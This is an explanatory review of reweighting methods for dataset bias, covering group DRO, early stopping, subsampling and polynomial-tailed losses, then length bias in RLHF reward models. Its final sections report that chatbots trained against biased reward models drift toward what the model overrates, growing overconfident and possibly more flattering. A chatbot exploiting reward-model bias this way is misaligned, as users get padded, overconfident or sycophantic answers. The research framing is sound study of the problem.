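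This is weaker than the linear result because it describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not find. Most real networks also have bias terms, which violate the second condition. Several networks could share the largest margin and still make different predictions on new examples. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a related theorem and notes that the weights may still influence which of these solutions training reaches.

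The weights still matter if the model cannot separate the data. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then help determine a linear model's final boundary. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies last-layer retraining in this situation, where the retrained layer has too few parameters to fit every training example.

Even exact propensities do not stop a network that can fit every training example from relying on the background. With weights of 1/p(y|b), a model that uses only the background does no better than guessing on the weighted data. But a large network can use the background for most photographs and recognise the few turtles on beaches individually, perhaps by a particular rock. Its weighted loss can then approach zero while it still relies on the background for every new photograph.

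### Larger models do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern on CelebA and Waterbirds. They knew the bias feature of every training image and weighted each one by one over the share of its group, meaning its combination of label and bias feature. For CelebA, they trained a residual network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from a fixed network's output. The table gives the error on the worst group (in %):

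| Dataset | Weighted model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all the data | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | 90 features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all the data | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Without weights, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, whatever the model size. The weights therefore did little or nothing for the largest models. But larger models had a lower average error, so someone who checked only the average would have preferred them.

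Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising the fewest examples. Suppose that among 1,000 photographs of turtles and tortoises, five conflict with the background and another 30 are too murky to show the shell. A network that relies on the background has to memorise five photographs, while one that relies on the shell has to memorise 30. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorising, and weighting the photographs doesn't change either number.

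Their simulations support this account. They generated 3,000 examples, 90% of which fitted a shortcut that was much less noisy than the genuine feature. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for large ones. When they replaced the shortcut with noise, or made all groups equally large, larger models did better than smaller ones.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of this result for linear models with many additional noise inputs, which let the model memorise individual examples. If at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples fit the shortcut, and the shortcut is much less noisy than the genuine feature, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, with or without weights. Without the noise inputs, the worst-group error with weights can be below a quarter. These conditions are extreme, and they acknowledge that networks may also rely on a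 shortcut for other reasons, such as its simplicity.

### Stopping early

The simplest response is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied group DRO, which keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. On CelebA, networks trained to the end had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with or without group DRO. By then, training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so almost no loss remained to reweight.

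With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3%, but ordinary training fell to 25.0%. Early stopping therefore helps correct bias only when combined with a method that emphasises the rare groups.

The same paper also tested fixed weights, the inverse of each group's frequency, which it applied by weighted sampling. For every method, the researchers chose the stopping time and the strength of the L2 penalty by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test data (in %):

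| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Fixed weights recovered most of the benefit on the images but none on MultiNLI, where the researchers think the weights overemphasised the rarest group. Choosing when to stop training also required validation data with group labels, the same hidden requirement as in Just Train Twice.

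Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why the weights help at first. They trained a small convolutional network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, all four classes improved together by step 70.

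To derive these times, they replace the network with a simpler model in which the internal representation of each example is a free vector, and use a squared loss. The model learns each distinction at its own speed. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. With weights proportional to one over the square root of the class frequency, it takes only

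√2 × √(R + 1)/(√R + 1)

times as long, which is always less than √2. For R = 100, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.3.

These weights are milder than inverse frequencies. By the same formulas, full inverse frequencies would make the model learn to tell rare classes apart √R times sooner than common ones. Weights that balance the loss therefore may not balance the speed of learning. However, the simplified model has no images, and so no shortcuts, and it describes only how quickly a network fits its training data. Applying it to dataset bias assumes that bias-conflicting examples behave like a rare class.

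If weights matter most at the start, the annealing that Do and colleagues used, which introduces them gradually, may waste some of their effect.

### Keeping the parameters small

An L2 penalty preserves the effect of the weights by preventing the steepness from growing indefinitely. But the size of the correction then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. In the example with two animals, a weight ratio of 256 moves the boundary by 0.92 at a = 3 but only by 0.46 at a = 6. Exact propensities determine the right ratio but not the right steepness. Byrd and Lipton object that this makes the correction depend on a setting unrelated to the propensities, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

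Strong penalties can work well in practice. In their 2020 experiments on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, so that even large networks no longer fitted all the training data. The worst-group error of the large weighted networks fell considerably, although a small network still gave the best result. On Waterbirds, large models with a strong penalty did better than small ones. The stronger penalty raised the average error of large weighted models on both datasets, however, and in the 2019 paper it didn't help BERT on MultiNLI.

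### Discarding examples

Subsampling discards randomly chosen examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Unlike weighting, it changes which examples the network has to fit. In the earlier count of murky photographs, only five of the 1,000 conflict with the background, so a subset with equal numbers of each animal on each background could contain at most eight photographs. Half of them would conflict with the background and probably none would be murky, so the network would have to memorise less if it relied on the shell than if it relied on the background.

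Subsampling worked well on CelebA. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with weights, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. After subsampling, larger networks also had lower average and worst-group errors than smaller ones.

Weighted sampling shows the network the common examples less often, but over enough epochs the network still sees nearly all of them and can fit them.

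Subsampling requires group labels and enough examples in the smallest group. In the coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, each wrong combination of digit and colour has only about three images, so a balanced subset would contain about 330 of the 60,000 images. That is close to the effective sample size of 370 under full balancing weights, so subsampling and weighting both have little information to use when counterexamples are this scarce.

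### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues keep all the data and let the network fit it, but change the loss. They argue that the weights stop mattering because cross-entropy has an exponential tail, so the loss falls very quickly once an example is correctly classified. Their alternative falls much more slowly, in the simplest case as 1/m for margins m above 1.

For the two animals, the loss becomes w₁/(a(2 + c)) + w₂/(a(2 − c)) once both margins exceed 1. The steepness a divides both terms equally, so it no longer affects the best position of the boundary. With a weight ratio of 256, that position is c = 1.76. Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear models and separable data, training with such a loss approaches a boundary that depends on the weights.

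In one setting that has been analysed, where one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the best weight for the rare class is about τ³, which keeps the two classes' influence on training balanced. Inverse-frequency weighting would give the rare class a weight of only τ. For an imbalance of 10 to 1, the best weight would be about 1,000 instead of 10.

They tested the loss on 2% of CelebA and on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs. The three figures in each cell are the accuracies without weights, with inverse frequencies, and with those weights raised to a power (2 for the faces and 1.5 for the animals). The test sets were balanced (accuracy in %):

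| Loss and length of training | Faces | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, to the end | 79.6 / 79.3 / 78.7 | 60.5 / 57.8 / 57.4 |
| Cross-entropy, stopped early | – / 84.9 / 85.1 | – / 62.5 / 61.2 |
| Polynomial tail, to the end | 78.5 / 80.7 / 82.7 | 56.4 / 60.4 / 63.0 |
| Polynomial tail, stopped early | – / 84.0 / 85.9 | – / 63.4 / 63.5 |

When the networks were trained to the end, weights did not help with cross-entropy but raised accuracy by up to 6.6 points with the polynomial-tailed loss. This supports the explanation that weights stop mattering because of the loss. The polynomial-tailed loss is less impressive as a practical remedy. Stopping early with cross-entropy beat training to the end with the new loss on the face images, and the two were about equal on the animal images.

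Subsampling also did well on the faces. The smallest group had 33 training images, so a balanced subset had only 132. Networks trained on such subsets reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for the polynomial loss with tuned settings and 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Subsampling and the polynomial loss had nearly the same average accuracy. But the subsampling results varied a lot between runs, and on cats and dogs subsampling reached only 58.5%, less than ordinary training.

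### Does training last long enough for this to matter?

Zhao and Thrampoulidis object that training approaches the largest-margin limit too slowly for the limit to explain much of what happens in practice. Even in linear models, convergence is exponentially slow. In the example with two animals, the steepness grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of steps t, so the boundary's distance from the midpoint is about ln(w₁/w₂)/ln t. With a weight ratio of 256 and a learning rate of 1, that distance would still be about 0.4 after a million steps and 0.2 after a trillion. They add that for neural networks, theorists can describe the limit explicitly only in special cases.

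The objection weakens the theoretical explanation but not the experimental results. Byrd and Lipton trained their networks for about 625,000 steps, and the effect of the weights had disappeared by then. Part of the reason may be simpler than the limit argument. An example's pull on the network is roughly its weight times 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the correct label. A dog with a weight of 256 and a probability of 0.9999 has a pull of 0.026, while a misclassified cat with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.1 has a pull of 0.9. Once the network has fitted the heavy examples, the light ones therefore have more influence on training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of "dog" answers was still changing long after the networks had fitted all the training images.

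Fine-tuning a language model for one to four epochs usually ends well before the model fits every training example. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, BERT still responded to the weights after fine-tuning of this length, which is consistent with the clear effects of weighting on BERT in the earlier experiments with MultiNLI and FEVER. In a single pass with loss weighting, the network has not yet memorised each example when it trains on it, so the weight multiplies a loss that is usually still large. Errors in the propensities then also have their full effect.

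Weighted sampling is riskier here because it can repeat an example many times in a single pass. In a set of 1,000 photographs with five counterexamples, full balance gives each counterexample a tenth of the total weight. A pass of 1,000 draws would include each of them about 100 times, as often as 100 ordinary epochs would, which may be enough for a large network to memorise all five.

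## Reward models that prefer long answers: weighting human preference data

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A bias in the reward model does more damage than one in an ordinary classifier, because this training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model overrates.

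The reward model turns the scores r of two answers into a probability that people prefer the first:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer that people chose, whatever their reason. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. Many reward models also give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and other formatting. Long answers tend to have more of these, so length and formatting are correlated bias features.

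### Weighting pairs by length

In a preference pair, the label is the answer people chose, and the bias feature is which answer is longer. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of 1,000 pairs:

| Preferred answer | Pairs | Propensity | Weight (1/p) | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 700 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1,000 |
| Shorter | 300 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1,000 |

After weighting, the examples where the rule "choose the longer answer" is right carry half of the total weight. Statistically, this is the easiest case so far, because counterexamples are plentiful and the effective sample size is still 840. The weights should also keep their effect, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet train their reward models for only one pass through the data.

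It is hard to decide how much of the preference for longer answers is a bias. With exact propensities, the ideal weighted model divides the odds that the longer answer wins by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, in every pair. If 65% of people would choose the longer answer in a pair, the weighted model gives it only a 44% probability of winning and ranks the shorter one first. This ranking is wrong if people chose the longer answer because it was more complete.

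Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons, but would win 60% on completeness alone, with raters' preference for length adding the rest. The right weights would then be 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for comparisons the longer answer won and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for those it lost, which would reduce its share of the total weight to 60%. But only the 70% can be measured from the preference data, so the 60% has to come from another source.

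*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) aim for a reward model whose scores don't depend on length when correctness is the same, rather than one that is neutral towards length in general. A wordy wrong answer should never beat a concise right one. They test this on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be short or long.

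A correction can also reduce length bias on average but leave a bias among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that adjusts a trained reward model's scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models then favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment. Weighting preference pairs avoids this mistake because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but the weights can still average over prompts that call for detail and prompts that don't.

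### Weights from a model's sensitivity to its data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet compute a weight for each pair without a propensity or a bias-only model. They start from RM-Bench, a test with 1,327 prompts in which every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Easy part, the correct answer has the more elaborate style; in the Normal part, both answers have the same style; and in the Hard part, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three parts.

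Their method, called patterning, has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model. They used the language model Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, after removing 2,504 pairs whose answers had become identical because the text was cut off.
2. Continue from the trained model with random noise added to each step, to collect many slightly different versions that still fit the training data.
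3. For each training pair and each part of RM-Bench, measure how the two losses vary together across these versions.
4. Choose a target. Theirs was to raise the loss on Easy by 2 units, lower it on Normal by 1, and lower it on Hard by 2.
5. Calculate the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should produce this target.
6. Train a new reward model with the new weights.

The quantity in the third step is the susceptibility,

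χ = −Cov(loss on the part of RM-Bench, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If the versions that do well on a certain pair also tend to do well on Hard, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. The weight of pair j is then

1 + α(χ⁺dμ)_j,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, dμ is the target and α sets the strength. The formula assumes that the losses respond in proportion to the weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that their changes are too large for this to be guaranteed, so it is an experimental finding that the weights still work.

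A weight from this formula can be negative, unlike an inverse propensity. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, the labels were swapped and the weight's absolute value was used, so the new model learned to prefer the answer that people had rejected.

### What the weights gained and lost

Without weights, the reward model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows the changes in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a separate test. The last row comes from a single run, while the other rows are averages over five runs.

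| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

With three targets, the gain on Hard almost exactly matched the loss on Easy. As with BERT on HANS, much of this change looks like a weaker preference for one answer rather than better judgement. Accuracy on Normal, where style can't help, fell slightly. But the reward model became much less dependent on style, since the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17.

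Wang, Donoway and Murfet took both the target and the test from RM-Bench, which favours the method. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but they also consulted it when choosing their settings.

Accuracy fell most on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is a helpful answer rather than a refusal. On the Easy part of this category, it fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. To find the cause, Wang, Donoway and Murfet looked for similar training pairs and found 2,112 in which people preferred an answer at least twice as long as the refusal they rejected. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. Setting these weights back to 1 reduced the drop in this category from 44 points to 13 and preserved the overall gain on Hard.

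This is an example of the danger of equal weights. A helpful reply is naturally longer than a one-line refusal, so a correction against length also works against helpfulness. Inverse propensities based on length would reduce the weight of the same pairs but would never swap their labels.

The version with 15 targets has a separate target for each part of RM-Bench in each of five categories, one of which is questions that sound alarming. With these targets, accuracy on the Easy part of that category fell by only 1.7 points, but the method swapped the labels of 18% of the pairs and lost more on RewardBench 2.

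The weights computed for Gemma 2 9B also worked for other sizes of the same model, raising accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the 2B version and 13.6 for the 27B version. The gain was only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids recomputing the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

### Separating formatting from length

With three targets, patterning tended to give less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer was longer. The correlation between the weight and the difference in word count was −0.23. The weight correlated more weakly with numbered lists (−0.075), bullet points (−0.073) and headings (−0.063), as if the method were also correcting for formatting.

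Wang, Donoway and Murfet then looked only at the 17,029 pairs whose answers differed by fewer than 30 words. The correlations fell to −0.006 for numbered lists, +0.005 for bullet points and −0.018 for headings, so nearly all of the apparent effect of formatting came from length. This finding is about the weights, though, and the reward model itself may still have favored lists.

Length doesn't explain most of the variation in the weights either, so the researchers tested whether a simple function of length would work as well. It did much worse (last row of the table). The resulting reward model scored 72.0% on Hard but only 46.3% on Easy, a clear overcorrection.

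The test is weak evidence about inverse propensities, because its weights were far more extreme. They fell by about 2.5 for each standard deviation increase in the chosen answer's extra length, so by that formula a weight is negative when the extra length is 0.4 standard deviations above average. Inverse propensities for a 70/30 split differ only by a factor of 2.3. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that a milder version of their length-only weights might have worked better.

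### Propensities for feedback

No published study appears yet to have estimated how well length predicts each preference, weighted the pairs by the inverse, and evaluated the resulting reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) comes close by sampling its training pairs to balance length, but it also uses a length penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an older approach that uses a product of experts to separate what people want from how long the answer is.

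Researchers have used estimated propensities on preference data for a different bias. Chatbot users rarely rate answers, but they sometimes copy them, which suggests that they liked them. People copy factual answers more readily than small talk, however, so the copied answers are not a fair sample of the good ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, simulated this on three datasets with known ratings. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a reward model explains:

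| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| StableDR (doubly robust) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting helped slightly on one dataset, made no difference on another and halved R² on the third. The problem is that it treats every answer that nobody copied as a bad one. A good answer that the user only read therefore gets the wrong label, which weighting cannot correct.

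ImplicitRM, the researchers' own method, estimates the probability that the user liked each answer and the probability that a user who liked it would act on that. It uses both to estimate how likely an answer the user didn't copy is to be good. When the researchers disabled either part of this correction, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to below 0.25. Propensities were therefore useful, but only together with a model of the missing labels.

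*CausalRM* (2026) also weights answers by the propensity to give feedback and adds a correction for wrong labels. It reports gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety tests, but these come from both corrections combined.

### Adding pairs instead of weighting them

If completeness and padding always occur together in the training pairs, weighting cannot separate them, but adding new pairs can. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) generates pairs with the same content at different lengths, and others with different content at similar lengths. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. A tie between a concise answer and a padded version of it trains the model to give padding no credit without lowering its scores for completeness. By choosing the ties with the largest predicted effect, Moya and colleagues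 needed fewer ties than with random selection to reduce reliance on misleading features by the same amount.

The largest published gains come from collecting far more data and selecting it carefully. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reproduce RM-Bench results for two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The one trained on the earlier Skywork data scored 70.5% on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard. Its successor, trained on 26 million selected pairs, scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%. Patterning raised accuracy on Hard but lowered it on Easy, whereas the new data raised accuracy on all three. But the new dataset had about 350 times as many pairs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of size.

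### When the bias moves to another feature

Reducing a reward model's preference for length can strengthen the effect of a feature correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

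The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models already tend to score confident answers highly. A length penalty could also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

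Weights computed from length alone carry the same risk, because they leave any link between confidence and preference in place. Adding confidence to the bias feature would balance that as well, but confidence is sometimes justified, so this would remove more of the legitimate signal.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that merely lowers quality can all get identical scores on a benchmark of fixed answers, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that a chatbot writes after training with the corrected reward model, or that the reward model picks from a large number of candidates. The researchers recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in those answers, along with correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such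 biases had reported enough to rule out a shift to another feature. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested their reward models only on fixed answers, and suggest studying the behaviour of a chatbot trained with such a model as a natural next step.
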